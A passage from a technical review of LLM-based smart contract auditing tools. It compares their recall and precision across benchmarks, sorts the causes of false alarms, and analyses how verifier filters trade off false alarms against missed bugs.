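The models' precision is hard to compare for the same reason. GPT-5.5 had a precision of 28.8% and Opus 4.8 had 20.1%. Opus may have raised more false alarms, or it may have reported more Medium bugs that were real but not on the list. Recall does not have this problem because it depends only on the listed bugs.

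### Dedaub's test on eight past audits

Experts can compensate for an incomplete list by checking the unmatched findings. Dedaub, which sells smart contract audits, did this for part of each report in a test it published in November 2026. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes how the firm gave AI agents the code from eight of its past audits without the results. Six of the projects were in Solidity, and the other two were for the Sui and TON blockchains. The projects ranged from a few hundred lines of code to more than 12,000. Dedaub's auditors had found 61 serious bugs (Medium severity or above) in them.

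The agents ranged from a leading model given a one-line prompt to pipelines that map the protocol, search for bugs in parallel and try to prove each one. A program matched their findings to the human reports. Dedaub then took each agent's ten most severe findings per project, and people reviewed those rated Medium or higher.

On average, 4.5 of the ten were already in the human report, and about 1.1 were serious bugs that the auditors had missed. The agents had rated the remaining 4.4 as low-severity or informational. These were not necessarily false, because the group would include an accurate note about a missing event log as well as a mistaken one.

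At least 56% of the top findings were therefore real, but they weren't all different serious bugs. All the agents together found 32 of the 61 serious bugs, an average of 4 per project, so a single agent can't have found an average of 4.5 different ones. Some of the 4.5 must have been minor issues from the human reports, or several findings about the same bug.

The figure also applies only to the top of each list, where an agent normally puts its strongest findings, so precision over the whole report could well be lower. The breakdown also implies that no finding an agent rated as serious was wrong. That would be a far better result than in any of the other tests, so it is safer to treat the 4.4 as unchecked than as true.

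Across the eight projects, the agents found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed, 2 of them High and 14 Medium. Under a strict comparison with the human reports, all 16 would have counted as false positives.

Dedaub ran its test in June 2026 and again in the autumn with newer models. On the six Solidity projects, which had 22 serious bugs, recall improved considerably:

| | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
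|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) agent | 23% | 45% |
| Leading model with a single prompt | 23% | 45% |
| Best purpose-built agent | 40% | 60% |
| All agents combined | 59% | 73% |

A plain prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra now beats the pipelines from June, at a cost of about $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines. The most elaborate pipeline had the highest score, but it cost $756 per 10,000 lines, and Dedaub had rerun it on only four of the Solidity projects.

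Recall was much higher for Critical and High bugs than for Medium ones. Across all eight projects, the agents together missed 2 of the 8 Critical bugs, 3 of the 14 High bugs and 24 of the 39 Medium bugs. A test such as EVMBench, which counts only High bugs, may therefore overstate how much an agent finds.

Mansouri concludes that AI agents cannot yet audit a contract on their own. Dedaub would lose business if they could, and its staff decided which of the new findings were real. But an audit firm has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many serious bugs its own people missed. The test's small size is a bigger weakness. A median of 45% on 22 bugs is about 10 bugs, which is consistent with a recall from 27% to 65%, and Dedaub ran each agent only once.

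### Which results can be compared

| Date | Tool and test | What counted as real | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Nine analysers on 69 small contracts | Labelled bugs | 42% combined | 16% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 on 52 exploited contracts | The type of attack that happened | 44% | 4% |
| 2023 | GPTScan on 72 contest projects | Ten bug types, including new discoveries | 83% | 57% |
| January 2026 | LLM-SmartAudit on 30 Sherlock contests | Bugs in the contest reports | 31% | 1% |
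| January 2026 | Hound on the same contests | Bugs in the contest reports | 0.6% | 20% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.5 on EVMBench, three runs | Listed High bugs | 66% | At least 32% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.5 with skills, three runs | Listed High bugs | 81% | At least 32% |
| November 2026 | Typical agent on Dedaub's audits | Bugs in the audit reports, plus confirmed serious ones | 45% (Solidity only) | At least 56% of the top ten |

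The precision figures don't show whether tools got better or worse between 2023 and September 2026, because the tests differed. GPTScan's 57% included credit for new discoveries, and it had to answer questions about only ten types of bug. GPT-5.5 scored 32% on a test that required it to match a short list of bugs rated High. GPT-4 scored 4%, but it had to answer 38 questions about every contract, while GPT-5.5 could choose what to report.

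Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. The seven EVMBench results without skills share the same code, list and scoring rule, as do GPT-5.5's results with and without skills. Dedaub's June and autumn results are also comparable, except for the pipeline that Dedaub only partly reran. The three tools on the Sherlock contests can be compared with one another. Comparing them with Heimdallr is less fair because its extra findings got a second look.

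On this evidence, better models can find more bugs without losing precision. In the same agent program, GPT-5.5 found more than twice as many listed bugs as DeepSeek while reporting fewer findings overall, so its recall and precision were both higher. Adding skills raised its recall by about 16 percentage points and left its precision unchanged.

The trade-off remains, though. Opus 4.8 found 15 more listed bugs than Gemini 3.5 Flash but reported 138 more findings, so only about one in nine of the additional findings matched a listed bug. Dedaub's test shows recall rising quickly with newer models, but gives no precision figure for June. Recall has therefore clearly improved during 2026, but how much precision has improved is less certain.

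## Finding out why a tool raises false alarms

A tool's precision shows how often its reports are correct, but doesn't explain its false alarms. A tool may wrongly report reentrancy because it has not read the function that prevents it, or because its prompt implies that every contract has a bug. Developers can often tell these causes apart by changing one input, such as the amount of code or the wording of the prompt, and running the tool again. Each version needs several runs because the output also varies by chance. In *When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, ChatGPT gave the same answers in all five runs for only 29 of 50 contracts.

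### A guard in another function

In this simplified vault, `_pay` sends the customer's money before setting the balance to zero:

```solidity
function withdraw() external nonReentrant {
    _pay(msg.sender);
}

function _pay(address to) internal {
    uint256 amount = balances[to];
    (bool ok, ) = to.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok);
    balances[to] = 0;
}
```

A tool that examines `_pay` without its caller will report the same flaw that the DAO had, but nobody can exploit it here. Because `_pay` is `internal`, outsiders cannot call it directly, and its only caller is `withdraw`. The `nonReentrant` modifier locks `withdraw` until the payment is complete, so an attacker's second call fails. Hu and colleagues describe this situation as a source of false positives.

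The guard is enough only if it covers every function that uses the balances. If the vault also has an unguarded function for transferring a balance to another customer, the finding is real. While receiving the payment, an attacker could call that function to move the balance, which is not yet zero, to a second account and then withdraw the money again from there.

False alarms caused by missing context often describe an attack that starts at an internal function, without identifying the public function an outsider would call. To test for missing context, a developer can run the tool on the flagged function alone, then run it again with the function's callers and every function that changes the same variables. If the alarm disappears, missing context probably caused it.

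*LogicScan* reports that giving the model the surrounding code cut the share of harmless functions flagged from 47% to 21% on contracts that attackers had exploited, and from 53% to 38% on contest projects. The version with more code also questioned the model over several rounds instead of one, which may account for some of the improvement. The finished tool still missed checks made elsewhere in the code. In 13 of the 75 false positives that the researchers analysed, a caller had already made the check that LogicScan reported as missing.

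### Attackers with powers they could not get

An LLM auditor may flag an attack that requires the attacker to already have something the project protects. For example, it may report that a thief with the administrator's key could raise the exit fee to 100% and keep every withdrawal. The report may be correct, but contests normally exclude bugs that require a stolen key.

Hu and colleagues name leaked administrator keys as a typical unrealistic assumption, but do not count how often it occurs. *SPECA* (2026) reports that 56.8% of the false positives in its audit of related software, the client programs that Ethereum's computers run, came from a mismatch between the tool's assumptions about attackers and the project's. The share could be quite different for smart contracts.

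Some tools encourage these assumptions on purpose. Heimdallr tells its model to assume that an attacker can manipulate the block's timestamp, make external calls return false values or raise almost unlimited money. This helps it find attacks that depend on unusual conditions, but it also produces impossible attacks that a later stage has to remove. Flash loans, which anyone can take out, make the assumption about money more realistic.

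The unrealistic power usually appears in the report as a condition, such as "if the owner is malicious" or "if the oracle is compromised". A developer can test for this cause by adding a list of trusted parties to the prompt and changing nothing else. If the finding disappears, the tool was probably missing the project's assumptions. The list has to be accurate, though, and an oracle that reads its price from a small exchange isn't trustworthy even if the developers call it trusted.

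### Unusual designs that are intentional

LogicScan looks for business-logic bugs by comparing a function with up to five similar functions from established contracts. It identifies the checks those functions share and uses a language model to determine whether the new function lacks any. This is a reasonable way to find forgotten checks, but it can also flag functions whose developers omitted a check on purpose. Such deviations from common design patterns caused 38 of LogicScan's 75 false positives (51%).

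One false alarm involved a contract for NFTs, tokens that each represent a unique item. Owners can authorise someone else, called an operator, to move all their tokens. Many NFT contracts stop owners from naming themselves as operator, but the flagged contract allowed it. This is harmless because owners can already move their own tokens.

The 51% is partly due to how LogicScan works, since a tool that searches for deviations will report some harmless ones. Ignoring checks that appeared in fewer than half of the retrieved functions lowered the false positive rate on the contest projects from 38% to 29%.

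False alarms about design choices tend to call something "missing" or "non-standard" without explaining what an attacker would gain. The developer can add the usual check to a copy of the code and rerun the tool. If the alarm disappears but the added check doesn't prevent any attack, the tool was objecting to the design. Another useful test is to give the tool the project's documentation, if it explains the choice.

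A missing check can still be a real bug. Euler Finance, a lending protocol, lost about $197 million in 2023 because it let borrowers donate their collateral without checking that enough remained to cover their debts. *LogicScan* contrasts this with another lending contract that makes the check before withdrawals. A filter that dismissed every departure from common practice would have dismissed the Euler bug.

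### Names and borrowed warnings

A language model may also react to a function's name instead of what the function does. A function named `unprotectedWithdraw` sounds dangerous even if its first line rejects every caller except the owner. In false alarms of this kind, the model often repeats the name or a comment without tracing who can call the function. Replacing the names with neutral ones throughout the project and removing the comments tests for this. The program's behaviour stays the same, so a consistent change in the findings must come from the wording.

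Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, ran a large version of this test. They used 88 pairs of small contracts covering 49 types of defect. The contracts in each pair were nearly identical, but only one had the defect. The original names often gave away the type of defect, so the researchers made a second set with neutral names. They tested 15 models in 18 configurations, since some models ran both online and in a compressed version on a laptop.

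Across all 18 models combined, switching to neutral names cut recall from 52% to 31% and the false positive rate from 29% to 23%. Names therefore helped the models find defects much more than they caused false alarms. Susan and colleagues blame naming for frequent false positives, but about four-fifths of the false positives remained after the renaming. The effect varied by model. GPT Oss 120B's false positives fell from 31 to 17, while those of Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning version rose from 21 to 24.

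These figures count a false positive only when a model reports the specific defect that the researchers had removed. They leave out the models' many other findings, which nobody checked for correctness and whose total number rose by about 20% after the renaming.

Another tool's report can mislead a model. When Susan and colleagues included Slither's warnings in the prompt, one version of Qwen3 30B produced 354% more findings that matched those warnings. Asking the models to challenge the warnings did not reliably prevent this. But the pooled number of true positives rose from 488 to 598, while false positives rose from 365 to 375, so the copied warnings were mostly helpful on these small contracts. They could do more harm on a full project where Slither produces hundreds of irrelevant warnings. Running the model with and without Slither's report would show how many false alarms came from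 the report.

### Advice reported as a vulnerability

Security guides recommend restricting access to functions, checking the results of external calls and using a recent compiler. A model that has learned this advice may report a vulnerability wherever a contract does not follow it. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Reasoning Approaches for Error Detection in Solidity Smart Contracts*, from March 2026, describes a model that reported an access-control bug in a fallback function, which runs when someone calls a contract without naming any of its functions. The function changed a stored value without checking permissions, but nobody could do any damage by calling it.

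A tool may report a recommendation as a vulnerability because its output format has no separate place for recommendations. Such a finding usually suggests an improvement without identifying a victim or a loss. The developer can test for this cause by asking the tool to list recommendations separately from vulnerabilities. If the finding moves to the list of recommendations, the original format probably caused the false alarm.

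The scoring can create the same confusion. In the March 2026 study, 46 of the 384 labels on the vulnerable contracts are for outdated or loosely specified compiler versions. A model that flags an old compiler could get credit on one of those contracts and a false positive for the same warning on a harmless one.

### Prompts that presuppose a bug

A prompt for "the five most serious vulnerabilities" in a contract doesn't allow for an answer of none, so the model may fill the list with weak findings. A sign of this is that every report has about the same number of findings, whatever the size or quality of the code. The developer can check by running the prompt on code that auditors have already examined and fixed, and comparing the results with those from a version that explicitly allows an empty answer.

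The published experiments show that a prompt's wording affects the false positive rate, but they do not isolate the effect of presupposing a bug because they change other parts of the prompt too. In *Logic Meets Magic*, GPT-4o-mini had a false positive rate of 85% when asked whether a contract was "vulnerable to any attacks". When it was asked about one named type of bug at a time, the rate fell to between 7% and 36%, depending on the type. The other four models' rates fell too.

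The two tests are hard to compare because the second used different contracts and, more importantly, because a developer who wants to check for all six types has to ask six questions. GPT-4o-mini's six rates add up to an average of about 0.75 false alarms per harmless contract, not much better than the 0.85 from one open question. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average rises from 0.71 with one open question to almost 2.9 with six narrow ones. Narrow questions may still produce better explanations, but these results don't show that they produce fewer false alarms overall.

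The March 2026 study compared a plain question with two other prompts, one telling the model to think step by step and the other telling it to consider several hypotheses before choosing. The table gives precision followed by recall.

| Model | Plain question | Step by step | Several hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% / 87% | 55% / 98% | 54% / 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% / 90% | 65% / 98% | 64% / 99% |
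| GPT-5 | 57% / 100% | 55% / 97% | 63% / 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% / 99% | 59% / 94% | 62% / 93% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65% / 84% | 65% / 70% | 65% / 59% |

The study concludes that reasoning prompts usually raise recall and lower precision. They did so with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but with GPT-5.2 they lowered recall and raised precision. A prompt that worked well with an older model may therefore need retesting on a newer one.

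Some of the study's figures are also hard to explain. With the step-by-step prompt, o4-mini's published precision and recall would require more false positives than there are harmless contracts. The researchers may have scored some models on a different mix of contracts, so small differences in the table mean little.

Susan and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that asked for careful analysis and told models to report only "realistically exploitable" risks. With neutral names, false positives fell by 28% and true positives by 26%, so precision hardly changed. The models flagged less code but got no better at telling defective code from harmless code. However, the benchmark counts some defects that nobody could exploit, such as wasteful computation, which the prompt told models to leave out. The loss of true positives might therefore be smaller on a benchmark limited to serious bugs.

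Settings outside the prompt can have a similar effect. *Large Language Model-Powered Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that generating more answers with more randomness produced more correct findings but also more false positives.

### Which early causes remain

*When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* sorted 375 of GPT-4's false positives by cause. The model came out in 2023, but later studies describe some of the same mistakes.

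| Cause in the early study | False positives | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding what the code is for | 191 (51%) | Design deviations were LogicScan's largest group |
| Expecting a protection that the code doesn't need | 124 (33%) | Seven of LogicScan's 75, plus the fallback function |
| Code that can never run | 45 (12%) | No separate count |
| Comments mistaken for code | 11 (3%) | No separate count |
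| Other | 4 (1%) | |

GPT-4 wrongly warned that adding a deposit to a customer's balance could cause an overflow, although all the ether in existence is far too little to cause one. It also flagged contracts for not using SafeMath, a library that prevents overflows, even when they did no arithmetic. LogicScan similarly flagged seven cases for lacking an explicit check that Solidity already provided.

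GPT-4 flagged one contract because of a dangerous line that the developer had replaced and kept only as a comment. Mistakes like this were rare, partly because developers seldom leave misleading comments. Current models may handle comments better, but the 2026 studies do not test this separately.

### Do stronger models read too much into harmless code?

*Logic Meets Magic* suggests that models that detect more bugs also tend to raise more false alarms. In its narrow-question test, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest recall and generally the highest false positive rate, while Yi-large flagged almost nothing and so found almost no bugs. The pattern was milder in the early ChatGPT study, where recall rose from 51% with GPT-3.5 to 88% with GPT-4, and the share of harmless cases correctly left unflagged fell from 70% to 66%.

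The March 2026 results are more worrying. With the plain question, precision fell from 70% for GPT-4.1 to 54% for GPT-5.2, barely above the 50% that a program would get by flagging every contract in a balanced set. *LogicScan* tested GPT-5.2 without special tools, which produced 423 false positives and only 95 true positives.

But smaller models weren't more precise. In the March study, GPT-4.1-nano had a precision of 55% and a recall of 81%, both lower than the full GPT-4.1's. LogicScan raised more false alarms with Qwen3 235B than with GPT-5. Susan and colleagues tested four pairs of models, each with one version that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. The table shows their results on the 88 pairs of contracts with neutral names.

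| Model | True positives without reasoning | True positives with reasoning | False positives without reasoning | False positives with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38 | 38 | 28 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 33 | 31 | 19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35 | 28 | 30 | 20 |
| Qwen3 30B | 25 | 17 | 26 | 9 |
| Total | 132 | 116 | 115 | 72 |

The reasoning versions had 37% fewer false positives but only 12% fewer true positives. If reasoning mainly led models to invent problems, we would expect more false positives.

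Some apparent false alarms come from assumptions missing from the model's input. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025) compares GPT-5 with the Certora prover on 25 properties of Safe, a wallet contract. Certora had proved all 25, but GPT-5's answers differed on 13 and were inconclusive on another. Six of the differences arose because Certora had checked a modified contract that couldn't run another contract's code as its own. GPT-5 was given the original, which could, and its answer that this broke the properties was correct. An evaluator who relied on Certora's results would have counted these six correct findings as false alarms.

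The evidence does not show that stronger models generally over-interpret harmless code. A model that detects more has more to report, and if it must give a single yes-or-no answer for a whole contract, even a minor observation can lead to a "yes". On EVMBench, where agents could choose what to report, GPT-5.5 had higher recall and precision than DeepSeek.

### Which causes grow with project size

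As a codebase grows, missing context probably increases faster than any other cause of false alarms. The more code there is between a function and its guard, the less likely a tool is to process both at once. Heimdallr, for example, limits each batch of contracts to 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models take as input. If a function and its guard end up in different batches, the model will process them separately.

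Tools are also likely to make more mistakes about attackers and design in large protocols. These protocols have more administrator roles and rely on more outside contracts, so a tool has more assumptions to get wrong. They also contain more custom code, and there may be nothing suitable to compare it with.

False alarms from misleading names and best-practice advice should grow roughly in line with the amount of code, so they make the report longer without necessarily lowering its precision. A prompt that asks for five bugs adds at most five false alarms if the tool uses it once per project, but could add thousands if the tool uses it for every function.

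This ranking is an inference from how the causes work, because none of these studies varied project size alone. LogicScan's results are consistent with the ranking. Even with the extra context, the tool had a higher false positive rate on the contest projects than on the exploited contracts, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

### Label a sample and fix the largest group

A developer can use these causes to decide what to improve first:

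1. Collect the findings that triage rejected from several projects, and merge those that rest on the same mistake. Set aside accurate findings that were merely too minor or outside the rules, because the tool didn't misread the code.
2. Choose about 60 of the remaining false alarms at random. Picking memorable ones would exaggerate the strangest mistakes.
3. Give each alarm one label for the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have prevented it. If a tool overlooks a guard and then imagines an attack, the label is missing context. Use the tests above for unclear cases, and keep an "other" group.
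4. Ask a second person to label some of the sample independently. Frequent disagreement means that the definitions need work.
5. Count the labels and start with the largest group. If 24 of the 60 alarms come from missing context and 9 from unrealistic attackers, the 95% intervals are about 29–53% and 8–26%, so the order is fairly certain. If the counts are 15 and 12, label more alarms or start with whichever problem is easier to fix.
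6. Change one thing, then rerun the tool on the same projects and on at least one new project. Count the real bugs as well as the false alarms, and label a new sample before choosing the next change.

The choice of which cause of false alarms to fix first can make a large difference to precision. LogicScan had 177 true positives and 75 false positives, a precision of 70%. Eliminating all 13 false alarms about checks in callers would raise precision to 74%, while eliminating the 38 about unusual designs would raise it to 83%. Both figures assume that the fix removes no true positives, which is harder to achieve for unusual designs because some of them, like Euler's, are real bugs.

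## Filtering findings before a person reads them

Fixing the causes of false alarms one at a time is slow, and some false alarms will always remain. Many tools therefore let the auditor report every suspected bug and add a verifier, which discards findings it classifies as false. A verifier may reason about a finding or compare it with facts about the code, without running an attack. Verifiers make mistakes too, so a developer needs to know how many real bugs they remove as well as how many false alarms.

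### The three steps of Heimdallr's verifier

Heimdallr's auditor tends to over-report. It picks out risky functions and examines them in several passes, using notes on similar past attacks, hostile assumptions and the constraint solver Z3. It then tries to link separate findings into longer attacks. Each finding records the function where the attack starts, the conditions it needs and the reasoning that connects them.

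The verifier uses the same language model as the auditor. Hu and colleagues describe three steps:

1. **Recheck the whole call path.** The model follows the attack from its starting function and checks whether the code along the way would allow it. In the earlier vault example, it should notice the lock on `withdraw` and drop the reentrancy finding about `_pay`.
2. **Merge findings with the same root cause.** A second model turns each finding into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar findings getting similar numbers. A clustering program groups them, and the language model chooses the finding it is most confident about in each group. Heimdallr attaches the other attack paths to that finding.
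3. **Drop findings that need an implausible attacker.** These include attacks that require a dishonest developer or a misbehaving oracle. Mistaken assumptions of this sort caused more than half of the false positives in *SPECA*'s audit, so this step could remove a lot.

Each step can also lose a real bug. The second may merge two different bugs because their descriptions are similar. The third may misclassify a manipulable price as a misbehaving oracle and drop the flash-loan attack described earlier. Because the third step runs after the merge, it could also discard a whole group if the finding chosen to represent it requires a stolen key, even if another attack path in the group does not.

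### What the verifier removes

Hu and colleagues ran Heimdallr with and without the verifier on the 30 Sherlock contests. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the verifier raised precision from 23.18% to 52.64% but cut recall from 92.45% to 78.92%.

Suppose the contests contained 100 real bugs. At these percentages, Heimdallr without the verifier would find about 92 of them in a report of 399 findings, so about 306 findings would be false. With the verifier, it would find about 79 in a report of 150, leaving about 71 false. The verifier therefore removed 77% of the false alarms and 15% of the real bugs that the auditor had found.

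The last two columns of the table apply the same calculation to all six models.

| Model | Recall without and with verifier | Precision without and with verifier | False alarms removed | Real bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% → 79% | 23% → 53% | 77% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% → 62% | 14% → 51% | 89% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% → 57% | 31% → 68% | 83% | 18% |
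| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% → 40% | 28% → 64% | 82% | 19% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 45% → 35% | 37% → 63% | 74% | 23% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 38% → 33% | 29% → 69% | 84% | 15% |

Haiku's verifier removed the most false alarms, but it also discarded more than a quarter of the real bugs. Verification raised F1 with every model. F2, which gives missed bugs more weight than false alarms, rose from 0.58 to 0.72 with Sonnet. With GPT-oss-120B it fell from 0.43 to 0.38, so the verifier made that version worse for a developer who cares mainly about missed bugs.

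The abstract of the Heimdallr paper reports a recall of 92.45% at a cost of $2.31 per 10,000 lines, but the recall is for the version without the verifier, and the paper lists the cost for the version with it. A developer who uses the complete system should expect a recall of 78.92%.

The removal rates are approximate. They are calculated as if the published percentages pooled all 30 contests, but those percentages may be averages over contests. Some of the missing false alarms may be duplicates that the second step merged. If 100 of the 306 were duplicates, the verifier would have rejected only 135 of the other 206, or 66%. If the researchers manually checked unmatched findings only for the complete version, some of the rise in precision comes from the extra checking. The experiment also tested the three steps together, so it does not show how much each one contributes.

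### The severity of the lost bugs

Of the real bugs that the verifier wrongly discarded, 91.89% were Medium or Low severity, 8.11% were High and none were Critical. These percentages match 34 and 3 bugs out of 37, so the sample was probably small.

Hu and colleagues consider this loss acceptable, but Sherlock's contests accept only High and Medium findings, so if the grades come from the contest reports, there were no Critical bugs for the verifier to discard. The share of High bugs among those discarded also means little without knowing how many High bugs the auditor found. In ScaBench, about 21% of the listed bugs are High or Critical. If the share was the same here, Sonnet's verifier would have discarded about 6% of the High bugs its auditor found, compared with 15% of all bugs. That difference would be useful, but losing three High bugs in 30 contests could still be expensive.

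A developer can estimate how many real bugs a verifier discards by saving the findings it rejects and checking a random sample. With Sonnet, the verifier rejected about 249 findings for every 100 real bugs in the contests, and about 14 of those 249 were real. A random sample of 100 rejected findings would therefore contain five or six real ones on average.

### Letting static analysis decide

In Heimdallr, a language model makes the final decision. *TRACE* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses a static analyser for that decision and a language model only to interpret and complete the code. The tool looks for access-control bugs, which let outsiders use functions that should be restricted.

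The model, GPT-4o, first picks out functions that send money, change stored values, call other contracts or destroy the contract. It then writes enough code around each function to make it compile, which matters because only 5 of the 83 projects in the main test compiled without manual repairs. The static analyser then looks for a check on the caller's identity in the function, its modifiers and the functions it calls, and reports any risky action that could run before such a check.

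On those 83 projects, TRACE reported 40 real vulnerabilities and 6 false positives, a precision of 87%. Chen and colleagues also asked five language models to find the same kinds of bug directly. DeepSeek-R1 was the most precise of the five, with 26 true positives and 156 false positives, a precision of 14.3%. Newer models might well do better.

GPT-4o caused four of TRACE's six false alarms by introducing vulnerabilities while completing secure code. The other two occurred because the analyser follows calls only three levels deep and missed checks further down. A deeper search could prevent those two but would take longer.

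TRACE's precision probably comes largely from its narrow rules. In a separate test on 5,000 deployed contracts, which already compiled, the researchers skipped the language model and ran only the static analysis. It produced 91 true positives and 11 false positives, a precision of 89%. Slither produced 90 true positives and 71 false positives.

The rules may also hide real bugs. An ordinary withdrawal function lets anyone take out their own money and then updates their balance. To avoid flagging such functions, TRACE treats a transfer as risky only if no stored value changes along with it. But this rule would also exempt an unprotected function that sends the whole vault to any caller and updates a counter. TRACE found 14 of 15 known vulnerabilities in a small set of older contracts, but Chen and colleagues give no recall for the 83 projects.

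Another option is to leave the decision to the language model but supply it with facts from static analysis. Susan and colleagues recommend this after finding that models often repeated Slither's warnings instead of evaluating them. They suggest giving the model a map of the possible paths through the code, which Slither already computes but does not expose through its current interface for language models.

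*Wake 5* (2026) tested a similar idea on a program that helps run a blockchain. Three models reviewed 134 cases, 55 of which were real bugs. When the models had tools for looking up definitions, callers and other facts about the code, their combined false positives fell from 39 to 30, and their combined true positives fell from 105 to 102. The gain is modest, partly because one model used the tools in only about a third of its runs.

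### Voting on rules or findings

*LogicScan* filters its auditor's rules before they can cause false alarms. When it compares five similar functions, a check must appear in at least three of them to become a rule. LogicScan uses a dictionary to help it recognise different names for the same check, such as `is_owner` and `only_owner`. If two checks contradict each other and have equal support, LogicScan drops both.

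Besides the improvement on contest projects described earlier, voting lowered the false positive rate from 21% to 13% on contracts that attackers had exploited, and from 10% to 7% on widely used ones. The results do not show how recall changed, but voting could cause LogicScan to miss bugs. For example, if only two of five similar lending functions check that a borrower can still cover their debts, LogicScan drops the rule requiring that check and may not flag a new contract that lacks it.

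The finished tool's results vary by dataset:

| Dataset | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited contracts | 66 | 19 | 78% | 94% | 85% |
| Contest projects | 111 | 56 | 66% | 83% | 74% |
| Both | 177 | 75 | 70% | 87% | 78% |

The abstract gives only the F1 of 85%, which applies to the exploited contracts. The combined precision of 70% leaves out 18 false alarms on widely used contracts, which would lower it to 66%.

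A developer can also run an auditor several times and keep only findings that recur. Suppose a real bug has a 70% chance of appearing in each run and a random false alarm has a 20% chance. Keeping findings that appear in at least two of three runs would keep 78% of the bugs and only 10% of the false alarms. But a bug with a 30% chance per run would pass this filter only 22% of the time, even though the three runs together had a 66% chance of finding it. The filter would discard many of the bugs that are hardest to find. It also would not remove a false alarm that appears in every run because the model always makes the same error on the same line.

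### Pairing an auditor with a critic

In GPTLens, the 2023 system from Hu, Huang and colleagues, a language model acts as both auditor and critic. The critic reads the code and the auditor's explanations, then scores each finding for correctness, severity and how much an attacker could profit.

In one example, the auditor proposed three vulnerabilities. The first two were false positives, one because the auditor overlooked a condition in the code and the other because it did not account for Ethereum completing one transaction before starting the next. The critic gave both low scores and gave the highest score to the third, which was real. This shows that the method can work, but one contract is not enough to estimate how often it does.

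Larger tests come from ordinary software. In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a verifier checks the claims of several expert agents. It cut false positives on 130 harmless code samples from 119 to 78, which raised precision from 52.6% to 62.9%. Recall stayed at 100%.

The perfect recall is less impressive because without the verifier, the system flagged nearly every sample. About half of the samples were vulnerable, so flagging all of them would have given a precision of about 50%. Even with the verifier, the false positive rate was 60%, which would give a precision of less than 2% in a project where 1% of functions are vulnerable.

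*LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) reports a much larger reduction. Its language model removed 91% of the false positives produced by Semgrep, a static analyser for general code, cutting them from 225 to 20. This figure does not show whether the model also discarded reports of real bugs. In a review of similar systems, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that coding agents can remove most of a security analyser's false positives but may also suppress real vulnerabilities.

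### Nethermind's validation layer

AuditAgent, a commercial tool from Nethermind, assigns each finding a confidence level and discards those below a threshold. By Nethermind's count, this validation cut the tool's findings on EVMBench from 3,230 to 798, while recall fell from 74% to 67%. EVMBench lists 120 bugs, so validation discarded about 9 of the roughly 89 that AuditAgent had found.

Nethermind does not publish a precision for this test, but the counts give a lower bound. At least 89 of the 3,230 original findings (2.8%) were real, as were at least 80 of the 798 left after filtering (10%). (A chart caption labels the 3,230 and 798 as false positives instead of findings. If so, the lower bounds are 2.7% and 9.1%.) True precision could be much higher because EVMBench omits many real bugs.

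Even after validation, AuditAgent reported about 20 findings per project. GPT-5.5 without skills found almost the same number of listed bugs, 79, with about 7 findings per project. But AuditAgent may have reported more Medium and Low issues, which could not count as matches because the list contains only High bugs. GPT-5.5 is also a newer model, and different evaluators scored the two tools.

Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) calls the 67% recall conservative because it excludes bugs that validation removed. But 67% is the relevant figure for a customer who receives only the filtered report.

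A developer can also set a much stricter threshold. Heimdallr produced 131 findings in three live Sherlock contests. In the only contest with final results, its developers submitted just its highest-confidence finding. The judges accepted it as High severity, which put Heimdallr about 19th among 548 participants. One accepted finding is not enough to estimate the precision of the rest, but it shows that a very short report can do well in a contest.

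### How successive filters combine

The recalls of successive stages multiply. If an auditor finds 90% of the bugs and a verifier keeps 85% of those, the final recall is 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77%. A later filter cannot recover a bug that an earlier stage missed or discarded.

TRACE reports that, in a sample, GPT-4o found 97% of the sensitive functions and left 95% of the functions unchanged when completing the code. At most about 92% of sensitive functions therefore reached the static analyser in their original form.

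A filter raises precision by removing a larger share of the false alarms than of the real bugs. If it keeps a share s of the real bugs and a share f of the false alarms, it multiplies the ratio of true to false findings by s/f. The Sonnet verifier in Heimdallr kept 85% of the real bugs and 23% of the false alarms, multiplying the ratio by 3.7. The next table shows the effect of adding more filters, assuming each does equally well on the findings that remain.

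| Filters after the auditor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 23% |
| One (measured) | 79% | 53% |
| Two | 67% | 80% |
| Three | 58% | 94% |

Three filters would discard 38% of the bugs that the auditor found, even though each discards only 15% of those it receives. The precision figures for two and three filters are also probably too high. The second filter receives only the false alarms that passed the first, and if the two work similarly, many of those will pass the second as well.

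*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses this effect mathematically. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of false findings on average. If each false finding has a 30% chance of passing each check, two checks leave 9% of them. If the verifier always accepts the same 30% and always rejects the rest, two checks still leave 30%. In general, when the chance of acceptance α varies between false findings, the share that survives k checks is the average of αᵏ.

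One of Han's examples lies between these extremes. Half of the initial answers are correct, the verifier never rejects a correct one, and its verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Number of checks | Precision if errors are independent | Precision with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
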